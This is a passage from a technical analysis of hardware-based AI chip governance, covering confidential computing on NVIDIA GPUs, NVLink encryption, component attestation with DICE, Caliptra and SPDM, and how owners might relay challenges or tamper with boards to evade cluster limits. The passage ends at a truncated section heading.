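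The local table also has to be genuine. If the owner could add its own public key, it could decrypt traffic meant for an approved GPU and pass it to any number of unapproved ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring chip manufacture publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

Two other gaps remain. The owner could dissolve a group after an hour, form a new one with different members and carry the model across, so changes of membership have to be slow or rationed. The owner could also send data out through the host. A GPU in confidential mode hands its results to a virtual machine on the host, which decrypts them and can send them anywhere. The H100's PCIe connection carries up to 128 GB per second by Petrie and Aarne's figures, so it would be a fast way around a cluster limit that covered only NVLink. The die has to count all the data it sends to chips outside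 the group, over PCIe as well as NVLink.

### From the host CPU to the GPU

Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA protects the PCIe connection on an H100. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, its system processor (the GSP) and the driver in the confidential virtual machine agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect traffic with the security processor SEC2. The other 32 protect traffic with the eight logical copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each copy engine has four keys, because each direction has separate keys for ordinary and privileged software.

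A batch of training data then takes this route.

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the batch with a copy-engine key. It does this in private memory, which the CPU protects from the rest of the host.
2. It puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, which is memory that the host and the GPU can both read.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of the GPU's memory.
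4. The GPU does its calculations. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory.
5. A copy engine encrypts the results and sends them back through a staging buffer.

Commands to the GPU travel over separate encrypted or signed channels. A firewall on the GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read the whole register space in normal and confidential modes. In normal mode, about 8% of reads returned something other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned a value, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations are for.

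PCIe switches and retimers on this route have access only to what is in the staging buffer, so they are outside the trusted computing base for the batch. However, Gu and colleagues found some unencrypted control information alongside the data.

### Why the CPU joins the trusted set

A GPU's attestation report can't confirm an owner's claim that a training run used a certain dataset, because the report covers the GPU's firmware and driver but not the dataset or the training program. The GPU can verify only that its code and data came from something that held the right session keys.

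The attestation that Gu and colleagues describe also goes one way, with software in the virtual machine checking the GPU. A regulator who wants to know what the GPU ran has to start with the CPU, which signs a measurement of the virtual machine's software. That software checks the GPU, sets up the encrypted session and records which code and data it sent. An owner who can break the CPU's isolation can record one dataset and send another, and the GPU will still produce a genuine attestation report.

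*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running cloud software in confidential virtual machines, calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor" for this reason. Its threat model also assumes that whoever houses the machine won't attack the hardware, for instance by probing its memory bus. A governance scheme can't assume this of an owner. Researchers have also found many flaws in the isolation features of AMD and Intel CPUs, and Gu and colleagues list a dozen papers on them.

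Newer hardware will eliminate the staging buffer, but the scheme must still trust the CPU. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, a GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. The CPU still decides which virtual machine the GPU belongs to and isolates that virtual machine, which must now also trust the GPU with its private memory. Both the CPU and the GPU must support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Gu and colleagues report that the first Linux support for the link encryption arrived in February 2026, and that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers at the time.

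Removing the CPU from the trusted components would require the die to collect the evidence itself. It could hash the code and data as they arrive in protected memory and sign a log of the hashes. The AES-GCM tags can't serve as those hashes, because the virtual machine knows the session key, and anyone with the key can construct two messages with the same tag. The die would need a collision-resistant hash function, which should be practical for training text because the text takes up little bandwidth.

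Hashes alone don't show what a training run was doing, so somebody has to check the developer's account of it. Petrie and Aarne describe an audit in which the hardware stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later gives the auditor the full memory contents for those moments, along with the code and data that lead from one to the next. By rerunning that stretch of training, the auditor would catch a false account without trusting the host. But the auditor would also see the model, which a company or government may refuse to allow.

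A regulator could sign approved training datasets, and the die could check the signature before using the data. The host would then only deliver the data, as it does with a license. Another proposal puts a separate trusted processor on the accelerator's data path, where it can observe everything entering the accelerator.

Some narrower claims can be checked without the CPU. A die can count its own operations and list the chips it exchanged keys with. Those records could be enough to enforce a rule about the size of a training run, provided the regulator knows about every chip, but they don't show what the run was for.

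### Three ways to treat NVLink

NVIDIA has handled its own GPU-to-GPU link in three ways, which makes it a useful comparison of how much to trust a switch.

Hopper's ordinary confidential mode is the strictest. NVLink and the NVSwitches are outside the trust boundary, so a copy engine must encrypt data before it leaves one GPU and another must decrypt it on arrival. In practice, customers could not use this for multi-GPU work. NVIDIA allows only one GPU per virtual machine in this mode and rules out communication between GPUs (NVIDIA 2025, release notes).

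Customers who needed eight GPUs got a looser mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but sends everything on NVLink as plaintext. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier*, the tool that checks such a system, explains that the mode "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data" because passing data through the copy engines adds delay and can slow some workloads. The tool attests all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches, compares the results with a policy, and checks that the devices are connected in the expected layout. All of these devices must be assigned to one virtual machine.

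Attesting a switch shows which firmware it loaded, but the wires on either side still carry plaintext. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, the person answering agreed that a physical attack could expose the data but said it would be hard, because an attacker would need an analyzer for a proprietary protocol, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These points are reasonable for a cloud customer, but under chip governance the user who might notice the disturbance is also the attacker. A smaller lab may still find the analyzer hard to get, but a government program has years to build one.

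Blackwell encrypts NVLink in dedicated hardware. According to an answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at or near the link's full speed. The feature arrived some time after the chip. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025 describes virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links, but its release notes from the same month still allow only one GPU per virtual machine. A user in the thread later reported a working eight-GPU B200 system with the 590 driver.

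| Mode | GPU-to-GPU data | Trust in NVSwitches | GPUs per virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary confidential mode | Must pass through copy engines that encrypt it | Untrusted | One |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Plaintext | Trusted after attestation, along with the wiring | Eight |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Link hardware encrypts it | Depends on which chips hold the keys | Up to eight |

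The last entry for Blackwell matters for a die-only design. If only the GPUs hold the keys, the switch forwards data it can't read. But if each link has its own key and the switch decrypts and re-encrypts the data, the switch has to be trusted. NVIDIA's white paper says that the NVLink pathway is encrypted but not where the keys are held. Confidential mode on Blackwell disables multicast, in which a switch copies one message to many GPUs. This might suggest that the switch has no keys. But Protected PCIe also disables multicast, and it doesn't encrypt NVLink, so the cause may be in the software.

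Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is supposed to extend the protected area from eight GPUs to a rack, so the encryption will have to cover traffic through the separate switch trays, which matter most for a limit on cluster size. Designers of a governance scheme would still need to know where the keys are and whether an outsider can enforce a smaller group inside the rack. Rack-scale isolation protects the customer who rents the rack, but it does not require the rack's 72 GPUs to reject connections to additional GPUs.

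### Switches that do arithmetic

Some network switches add up the numbers passing through them. In training, each GPU has its own gradients, and every GPU needs the total across all GPUs. NVIDIA's SHARP technology computes this total in the switch, so each GPU sends its gradients once and receives the sum. Without SHARP, eight GPUs using the ring method would each send 1.75 times as much data, and this ratio approaches two as the group grows.

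A switch can't add up data encrypted with AES-GCM, because adding two encrypted numbers doesn't give the encryption of their sum. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a switch that does this addition must take part in their protocol as its own node. It decrypts the incoming data, adds it up, and encrypts the result with its own key. This makes it a trusted endpoint, so it needs an identity key, secure boot and tamper protection, just as the accelerator does.

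If the scheme limits cluster size, the switch must also enforce the list of members. A compromised switch could pass the sum from one approved group to a second, joining the two into one large cluster while every GPU correctly reported a small one. A scheme that trusts only the GPU die would instead forbid arithmetic in the switch and accept the extra traffic.

Multicast is easier, since a switch can copy a message without reading it. If all the receivers share the sender's key, as they do in Petrie and Aarne's protocol, an untrusted switch could send each of them the same ciphertext. If each pair of chips has its own key, the sender has to encrypt and send a separate copy to each receiver.

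### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated the hardware needed. They assume that AES-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte, and divide the total by the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations that an H100 can do each second.

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Their estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | About 3% | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | About 11% | 11.4% |
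| PCIe | 128 GB/s | About 0.5% | 0.48% |

The PCIe formula in Petrie and Aarne's report has a misprint. It uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again, but the printed result of 0.5% fits the 128 GB/s that they give for PCIe elsewhere. The percentages represent computing power, energy or board space, not how much a workload will slow down. Petrie and Aarne expect dedicated circuits to do better.

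*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the slowdown from confidential computing on one server with eight B200s and an Intel CPU. It compares each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks, models and GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which builds confidential-computing software, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small.

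| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| One GPU answering requests, patched software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| One GPU answering requests, unmodified software | 34–39% less output |
| Eight GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8–3.6% less output |
| The same model on four GPUs | 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, the same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% less output |
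| Eight GPUs training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% longer per step |
| Eight GPUs training a mixture-of-experts model | 11% longer per step |
| Eight GPUs training the 41-billion-parameter model in FP8, a low-precision number format | 24% longer per step |

The headline loss of about 1 to 3% applies to inference (running a finished model) with well-chosen settings. The 30 to 40% losses come from software not designed for encrypted transfers. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the host is still copying out the last one. In confidential mode that copy has to finish first, so the GPU sits idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread on the host recovered nearly all of the loss.

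Sending commands to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode, because each one has to cross the encrypted channel to the GSP. This took 15.7 microseconds per command, compared with 3.45 without confidential mode. With eight GPUs in one confidential group, it rose to about 31 microseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and submitting it once. In a test with about 181 commands per step, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

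Asad and Grunseid then use the 12 microseconds to explain why each step of a real inference program took 2.28 milliseconds longer. They divide the 2.28 milliseconds by the 12 microseconds, get about 185 commands, and call this an exact match with the program's structure. It is hard to tell from their account whether they counted the commands independently, so the match may be weaker evidence than they suggest.

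Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange data constantly, and software changes can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Bandwidth between GPUs fell by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying, and small writes took about four times as long. The paper gives a loss of 10% for the collective operations used in training, but the bandwidths it reports work out to losses of 16% for one operation and 13% for the other, so the encrypted link seems to be slower than its summary implies.

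The training figures matter more for governance than the inference ones, since most proposals target large training runs. Petrie and Aarne guess that an overhead of 1 to 2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. Well-configured inference is close to the 1 to 2% level. By these guesses, training at 10 to 13% would be acceptable only with high-level support, and training in FP8 exceeds even the 20% limit.

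Even these training figures are probably too low for a frontier run, which uses many servers. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Data for another server must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, over the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this detour, but they found that the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 GB per second, with one processor core per GPU doing the encryption. In another test they got only 3.5 GB per second towards the GPU, compared with 51.6 without encryption. A modern network card can carry 100 GB per second, so the detour could leave most of its capacity unused.

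This is a limitation of the present implementation. If the GPU encrypted data for its partner in another server and the network card carried the ciphertext directly, as in Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the host would not be involved. TDISP could also restore direct access if both the GPU and the network card support it, but the card could then access the protected memory and would have to be trusted.

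The B200 results need an independent check. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA also reports low single-digit percentage losses for inference, but NVIDIA sells the chips, so its report isn't independent. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found the same encrypted command channel and staging buffers on the H100, but did not measure the slowdown of a full workload. They cite half a dozen papers on the performance of NVIDIA's confidential computing, several of them on the H100 or on moving data faster. H100 figures can't establish the slowdown on Blackwell, because Blackwell encrypts NVLink in different hardware.

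Asad and Grunseid publish their unfavorable results and describe an early run that showed a 16% loss instead of the true 2% because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They warn that most of their eight-GPU inference figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Their results are good evidence that encrypted inference can run with little performance loss on one server. Their evidence about training is much weaker because it covers only three configurations on one machine.

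License and location checks avoid nearly all of these drawbacks. They involve a few short messages and don't need confidential mode, so a regulator could adopt them without slowing the main workload.

### What ciphertext still gives away

Even when the data is encrypted, a switch can record which chips are communicating, how much they send and when. Training produces regular bursts as the GPUs exchange gradients after each step, so an observer could probably distinguish training from inference and estimate how long each step takes. Hiding these patterns would require sending dummy traffic all the time, which wastes bandwidth and power.

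NVIDIA's implementation exposes somewhat more. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GSP are encrypted but the queue that holds them is not. Anyone who controls the host can see the positions of the next command to read and write, and could change them to repeat, reorder or skip commands. They also found that large transfers through the GSP take measurably longer than small ones, which reveals their size. SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected, including the signal that it has wiped a block of memory.

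An owner running its own workload learns little from these leaks, but a company that rents its GPUs could lose commercial secrets. For a regulator, tampering with the queue is the more serious problem. If a scheme counted a "finished" signal as proof that the GPU had erased a model, the owner could forge the signal, so the die would have to sign the proof itself.

Encryption also can't guarantee that the board delivers data. An owner can cut the power, unplug a cable or drop packets between two GPUs. This is harmless for a cluster limit, because a chip cut off from others does less work. For a workload claim, though, the owner may want to block reports, since a missing one could hide a run that broke the rules. The die can number its reports and keep the latest number in memory that survives a power cut, so that an inspector can see a gap. If the owner withholds every report after a certain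 date, there is no gap, so the scheme needs to penalize missing reports, as it does with location checks.

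## Attesting every component on the board

Encryption protects against parts that only carry data, but not against a switch that reads the data to add up gradients, or the controllers that manage power and resets. An all-component design tries to cover these too by requiring every programmable part to prove which firmware it loaded. The server passes only if every part's report passes verification.

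### An identity built from the first code

If a management controller's firmware could use one fixed signing key, an owner who replaced the firmware could have the new version sign a report containing the old version's hash. Many chips avoid this by making the key depend on the firmware code, using DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security.

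CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware organization, uses DICE in Caliptra, a free root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their own chips. In simplified form, a chip with Caliptra starts up as follows.

1. The hardware reads a secret unique to the chip from its fuses, derives the first keys from it and erases the working copy.
2. Code in read-only memory hashes the first stage of firmware, *F*₁. It holds a secret *c*₀ that comes from the fuses, and computes *c*₁ = HMAC(*c*₀, Hash(*F*₁) ‖ *d*). HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret, and *d* records the chip's security state, such as whether somebody has unlocked its debugging features.
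3. The same code derives a key pair from *c*₁ and signs a certificate that lists Hash(*F*₁) and *d* beside the public key. It then hands *c*₁ and the key pair to *F*₁.
4. *F*₁ computes *c*₂ = HMAC(*c*₁, Hash(*F*₂)) for the main firmware, *F*₂, and certifies a second key pair in the same way. *F*₂ receives *c*₂ but never *c*₁.

An owner who changes one byte of *F*₂ gets a different *c*₂ and a different key, and the certificate for that key lists the hash of the altered firmware. DICE alone wouldn't stop this firmware from running, but it couldn't pass for the approved version.

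A bug in *F*₁ does more damage, because an attacker who exploits it may obtain *c*₁ and can then make a valid key and certificate for any *F*₂. The vendor's fix changes Hash(*F*₁), so a patched chip gets a new *c*₁ that can't be computed from the old one. A verifier can also reject certificates that list the flawed version.

Nobody can renew the factory identity at the bottom of this chain, so CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra design lets a buyer burn random values into spare fuses. This gives the chip a second identity that someone who stole the factory secret earlier can't derive. In a governance scheme, an inspector could do this when the server arrives. Caliptra has no revocation service for the second identity, so the inspector would have to keep a list of accepted certificates.

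### From a signed challenge to a verdict

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) gives parts from different makers a common way to report their firmware. NVIDIA's GPUs use it for their key exchange, and the NVSwitch exchange described earlier uses it too. A full check runs as follows.

1. The requester, usually the BMC, and the component agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms.
2. The component sends its certificates, which should lead back to its manufacturer.
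3. The requester sends a nonce. The component signs it together with the earlier messages, so nobody in between can secretly weaken the choice of algorithms.
4. The component returns a numbered list of measurements, signed with a fresh nonce.
5. The requester passes this evidence to the verifier, which compares it with reference values, checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates, and applies its policy.

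NVIDIA says that for a ConnectX-8 network card, the list in step 4 starts with the firmware version, a hash of the security controller's firmware and a hash of the configuration that the server's maker chose. NVIDIA certifies the identity of its network chips and publishes their reference values, so a regulator who accepts a report from one of these chips relies on NVIDIA for both.

Reference values come in files organized by firmware package. For the switch tray of a GB200 rack, NVIDIA publishes three sets, one for each update package. The BMC package always includes firmware for an FPGA, so an operator who updates only the BMC or only the FPGA can get a mismatch without making a mistake. The tray's two switch chips share one reference value, and a part that stores two copies of its firmware has the same value for both, so a tray in the middle of an update may fail the check.

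Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) divides a cloud operator's attestation policy into hardware and software checks. The hardware checks include whether an approved vendor made the part and whether it is in the expected data center. The software checks cover whether the code came from an approved repository and is the exact version meant for that machine. A cloud operator can make these checks using its own purchasing and installation records. Under chip governance, the operator is the party being supervised, so the regulator needs its own records or a way to audit the operator's.

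The Trusted Computing Group also insists that the verifier be able to grant or withhold something, because logging results where nobody checks them does not improve security. As with location checks, the authorizer could withhold the next license until the whole server had passed. The accelerator die would then enforce the result of the checks on the rest of the board.

### Roots of trust on the chip and beside it

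Caliptra is small enough for most large chips. CHIPS Alliance puts its area at about a quarter of a square millimeter, and it can produce its chain of certificates in under 200 milliseconds. Bryankel (2025) reports in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, that the full version 2.1 takes 1.64 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01% of an H100. Caliptra would take up a far larger share of a small logic chip or power controller.

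Large chips already had proprietary roots of trust, so Caliptra mostly adds openness and consistency. Outsiders can read its logic and firmware, and Bryankel reports that independent firms have formally verified the design. Several vendors can share one block instead of each designing its own and risking separate mistakes. However, CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures, certification and the security of the factory process to each chipmaker. Published source code also can't show that a finished die contains that design.

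Caliptra lets a chip require two signatures on its firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner, whose key the chip identifies through a hash in its fuses. CHIPS Alliance intended this for companies that run their own servers, but a regulator could hold the second key instead. The owner then couldn't install firmware without the regulator's signature, even if the vendor had signed it.

It is hard to confirm which shipping products include Caliptra. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) expected the first chips in 2026. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for server chips. After version 2.1 was released in October 2025, the consultancy ABI Research wrote that it knew of no vendor that had announced a specific product line. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no products.

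In 2026, the part of an AI server most likely to contain Caliptra is the baseboard management controller (BMC). ASPEED's *Server Management* lists Caliptra as a feature of the AST2700 BMC, and ServeTheHome, a server news site, saw the chip at a trade show in mid-2025. Axiado, which also makes control chips for servers, advertises a design with Caliptra inside. These sources don't show how many AI servers contain such chips. AMD (2026) didn't mention Caliptra when it launched its EPYC 9006 server CPUs in July. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that the CPUs' root of trust has post-quantum cryptography, which Caliptra also offers, but AMD could have built its own root of trust. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but ABI Research says the company uses a proprietary root of trust for each family of chips.

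Parts without a root of trust on the die can use an external one. The GB200 switch tray has separate external roots of trust for the BMC, the FPGA, the boot firmware of the tray's CPU and the NVSwitches. This arrangement suits older or simpler chips because their makers don't have to change the silicon.

An external root of trust reports the firmware it read from flash memory, which may differ from what the chip ran. An owner can put an interposer, a small circuit, on the wires between the flash memory and the chip. The interposer sends the approved firmware to the root of trust and different firmware to the chip. CHIPS Alliance says that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can defeat a separate root of trust this way. The attack is much weaker against a chip that also checks signatures in its own silicon, as NVIDIA's GPUs do.

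### Which parts can report on themselves

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the parts that answer SPDM requests over the board's management connections. These are the ConnectX and BlueField network cards, the NVLink 6 switch chip and the external roots of trust. The table adds the GPU, the host CPU and the parts that NVIDIA does not list.

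| Part | What signs its report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | A processor on the die | Covers the GPU's firmware and driver, not the rest of the board |
| NVSwitch | An external root of trust in the GB200 rack; the switch chip itself with NVLink 6 | Does not cover the wires on either side |
| ConnectX and BlueField network cards | The card's own root of trust | Does not show what the card is connected to |
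| BMC, FPGA and CPU boot firmware in the switch tray | External roots of trust | Interposers on the flash wires |
| Host CPU | The CPU, for a confidential virtual machine; the TPM, for the boot record | Flaws in the CPU's isolation |
| CPLDs, PCIe switches, retimers, power supplies | Nothing on NVIDIA's list | Many have updatable firmware that a verifier can't measure |
| Voltage regulators and clock chips | Nothing on NVIDIA's list | Some hold settings that an owner can change |
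| Cables, connectors, capacitors, board wiring | Nothing | No firmware to measure, so only physical inspection helps |

NVIDIA's list covers its own networking products, so another company's retimer or PCIe switch might support SPDM without appearing there. A regulator would still need that company's certificates and reference values. CHIPS Alliance has extended Caliptra's intended scope to BMCs, memory modules, power supplies and CPLDs, which would fill some of the gaps if the makers of those parts adopted it.

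Reports also differ in how much detail they give. BMC firmware usually ships as one large signed image, and one hash covers all of it. If the hash is wrong, the verifier can tell that something has changed but not what. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense are due to present a method at an industry summit in October 2026 that hashes each software package separately and combines the hashes into a tree, so a verifier could check one package on its own.

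### Genuine parts in the wrong server

A valid report shows that a genuine part somewhere loaded approved firmware. It doesn't show that the part is in the server under inspection.

Suppose an owner has a server A whose NVSwitch runs altered firmware and a clean server B. When the verifier sends a nonce to A's switch, A's BMC forwards it to B, whose switch signs it. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match, so A passes. One clean server could answer challenges for hundreds of others this way.

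NVIDIA's reference values don't prevent this. They leave out serial numbers, which differ from part to part, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. A verifier that uses only these values will accept any genuine switch running the right firmware. An inspector can stop the owner from using B's switch by recording which keys belong to server A and rejecting all others. But the owner could still move A's registered switch into a rack that only answers challenges, and put a different switch in A.

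Measuring response times doesn't help detect a relay at this scale. A relay through 100 meters of cable adds about a microsecond to the round trip, while a small security controller may take milliseconds to produce a signature.

Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list relay and substitution attacks among the challenges they met in extending attestation to whole racks. In the abstract of their June talk, they describe binding separate components into one trusted system as a problem for the industry to solve together.

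Some existing tools do part of this. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe verifier marks the GPUs as ready for work only after a topology check, the test of the server's layout described earlier. This should catch a missing switch or a wrong configuration, but NVIDIA doesn't explain how the verifier would catch a relay. The verifier also runs with administrator rights on the user's side, so under chip governance the owner would control it.

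The reliability of a GPU's signed statement about its neighbors depends on how the GPU identified them. If a neighbor, such as a switch, announces its identity in plaintext, a device in the middle can copy the announcement. It is much safer for the GPU and the switch to encrypt the link that carries the data, because then only the genuine switch can use that data.

That solution works only for parts on the data path. A BMC, CPLD or voltage regulator affects the GPU through reset lines and power supplies, which carry voltages rather than messages that can be signed. A genuine BMC on the board could answer every challenge while another controller drove the reset line.

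A platform certificate is a signed list of a server's components, often identified by serial number, that the manufacturer links to the key in the server's TPM. A buyer can compare the list with the machine that arrives to detect parts swapped in transit. But the list describes the server as it left the factory, so repairs make it out of date. Software under the owner's control also usually reads the current serial numbers, so the owner could falsify them. A list of public keys would be better because each part would have to sign with its own key, although a relay attack could still defeat it.

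Inspectors may soon be able to give every part in server A a certificate that names server A, using a specification that lets data-center operators issue their own certificates to devices over SPDM. CHIPS Alliance's program for the same summit includes a talk on the specification by engineers from Google and AMD. The device proves that the key in its new certificate belongs to the same hardware and firmware that it has attested. For now the method relies on vendor-specific messages, and its backers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5.

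### What a matching hash leaves open

Attestation helps with a bug in approved firmware only once the verifier knows about the bug and can identify the machines still running the flawed version. Until then, an owner who knows about it can exploit it and pass every check.

The hash also means little unless somebody has examined the code behind it. The Trusted Computing Group suggests either one thorough audit that all customers can rely on, or a public repository of the deployed firmware with a log that nobody can secretly edit. It admits that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code, and that opaque hashes offer no meaningful protection if a state compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. Under a treaty, a government might similarly distrust reference values from a vendor in a rival country.

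An owner could add a probe to a wire or replace a capacitor without changing the firmware, so every hash would stay the same. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and CHIPS Alliance only recommends countermeasures against attacks that disturb the chip from outside or analyze its power use.

Attestation can also miss changes made after startup, because most measurements record what a chip loaded when it booted. If an intruder takes over a running BMC through a network service and leaves its stored firmware alone, the recorded hash doesn't change, and the BMC will keep passing even if checks are more frequent. Resetting the BMC clears its memory, but a malicious setting in flash could survive.

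Caliptra can also run out of space for measurements. Its read-only code can hold at most eight from the rest of the chip before Caliptra's main firmware starts. If the chip tries to record more, CHIPS Alliance requires it to disable attestation until the next full restart. This is safer than sending an incomplete report, but the verifier then gets no report, even if the chip has not been tampered with.

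### Four hundred cases a month

The burden of attesting every component depends largely on how often legitimate parts fail attestation. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers with 40 attested parts each, and every month 0.1% of the parts give a mismatch that nobody can immediately explain. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, since operators don't seem to publish theirs.

All components: 10,000 × 40 × 0.001 = 400 cases a month

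GPUs only: 10,000 × 8 × 0.001 = 80 cases a month

If each case takes four hours, which is also an assumption, the larger number of cases would take 1,600 hours a month, or about ten full-time staff. Covering the GPUs alone would take two. Ten staff is affordable for a fleet worth billions of dollars, but at a rate of 1%, the all-component design would need about 100.

Interruptions could cost more than staff. A training run on 1,000 of these servers would have 40 mismatches a month, compared with eight if only the GPUs attested. The Trusted Computing Group says that the largest machine-learning systems have almost no spare capacity and that one bad signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. A regulator would probably have to let a server keep running while somebody investigated a mismatch, and an owner could use that time to cheat.

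False alarms also make real tampering harder to find. If an owner had tampered with ten parts, investigators would face about 40 innocent cases for every real one, and the owner could add more by causing harmless mismatches on purpose. A GPU-only scheme with 80 innocent cases would lower the ratio to eight to one if the tampered parts were GPUs, but it would not detect tampering with other parts.

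The calculation treats failures as independent, but many won't be. If a supplier published a wrong reference value for a network card, and each server had eight of those cards, 80,000 parts could fail attestation at once. This would be easy to recognize, but the operator would have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

Reference values also need continuing maintenance. The B300's firmware list has 21 rows. If a regulator accepted three versions of each, a server could be running any of about 10 billion combinations. The verifier can check each part separately, but no one could test how all the combinations behave. Accepting only the vendor's tested bundles would avoid this, but the owner would then have to update everything together.

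The file format isn't settled. NVIDIA follows the sixth draft of a standard for these files and warns that the format may change when the standard is final. For the switch tray, it tells users to cut six bytes from the start of each file and delete the first line of the converted output before comparing values. Nertney and Gilson also mention inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for policies. Every additional supplier has to produce correct files, sign them and keep them available for as long as its parts are in use.

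Repairs could outnumber mismatches. If operators replaced 2% of parts a year, again an assumption, the fleet would need 8,000 replacements a year. That is about 670 a month, compared with about 130 a month for GPUs alone. Each new part needs an entry in the regulator's records, and somebody has to confirm that the old one is gone, because a discarded part still has a genuine key and the owner could keep the part to answer challenges.

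NVIDIA's verifier checks with an online service whether a certificate is still valid, and it can optionally accept certificates that are "on hold" (temporarily suspended). If a flaw exposed the keys of a whole model of network card, revoking them would make every server with that card fail attestation at once. The regulator would then have to make owners stop using those servers or accept reports that an owner could forge. Each additional type of part that must be attested makes this more likely.

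### The dispute over breadth

Cloud operators have good reasons to want reports from every part. In Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip*, a Google executive argues that companies can jointly harden one block for use in many different chips. Bryankel similarly argues that consistency lets engineers strengthen one design instead of many uneven ones. The Trusted Computing Group adds that attestation makes it harder to slip counterfeit parts into the supply chain and lets operators confirm a repair even when the flaw could have made a device misreport its own state. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted soon after the block's 2022 launch that Microsoft and Google would require it in the compute, networking and storage chips they buy. ABI Research also says that cloud companies want these security features at low cost.

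These companies are protecting machines they own against counterfeiters, remote intruders and dishonest staff, and they want the check to work. Under a chip governance scheme, the owner has a reason to defeat the check by relaying its challenges to a clean rack, which removes much of the protection.

The designs of Petrie and of Petrie and Aarne imply that attesting every component is unnecessary, since they don't need most of the server to be trustworthy. If a claim depends on 40 parts being trustworthy, the owner only has to compromise the weakest one. More manufacturers also hold keys that certify parts, and anyone who stole one of those keys could make counterfeits that pass as genuine. On this view, money spent on attesting the BMC would be better spent on the accelerator die.

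That reply works against reports that replace encryption, as they do for NVLink in Protected PCIe. It is weaker against reports added on top of encryption, because an extra report can't make the ciphertext easier to read. The extra reports still cost money and produce false alarms, but they also give a covert owner more to fake consistently. Encrypting the links doesn't stop side-channel attacks, in which a hostile host infers secrets from small leaks. The Trusted Computing Group notes that these attacks may force some customers to trust parts of the host's software again.

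The two sides would disagree less if operators published their mismatch rates. At 0.01%, the example fleet would have 40 cases a month, and broad attestation would be an extra check that takes little work. Binding matters more than the mismatch rate, because if nobody can show which BMC drives the reset line, a perfect report from a BMC proves little about the server.

Attesting fewer parts avoids some of the problem. CHIPS Alliance gives the highest priority to devices that can handle users' plaintext, and the same rule would make sense for governance. That rule would require reports from the CPU when an owner makes a claim about a workload, and from any switch that adds up gradients, since encryption can't remove either from the trusted set.

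## What a compromised board component can do

Whether a component needs to prove which firmware it is running depends on what an owner gains by controlling it. Switches, retimers and network cards can read or change anything the GPU sends unencrypted. Management controllers and programmable logic don't carry that data, but they influence when the GPU starts and which firmware is in its flash memory.

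### Parts that control startup and power

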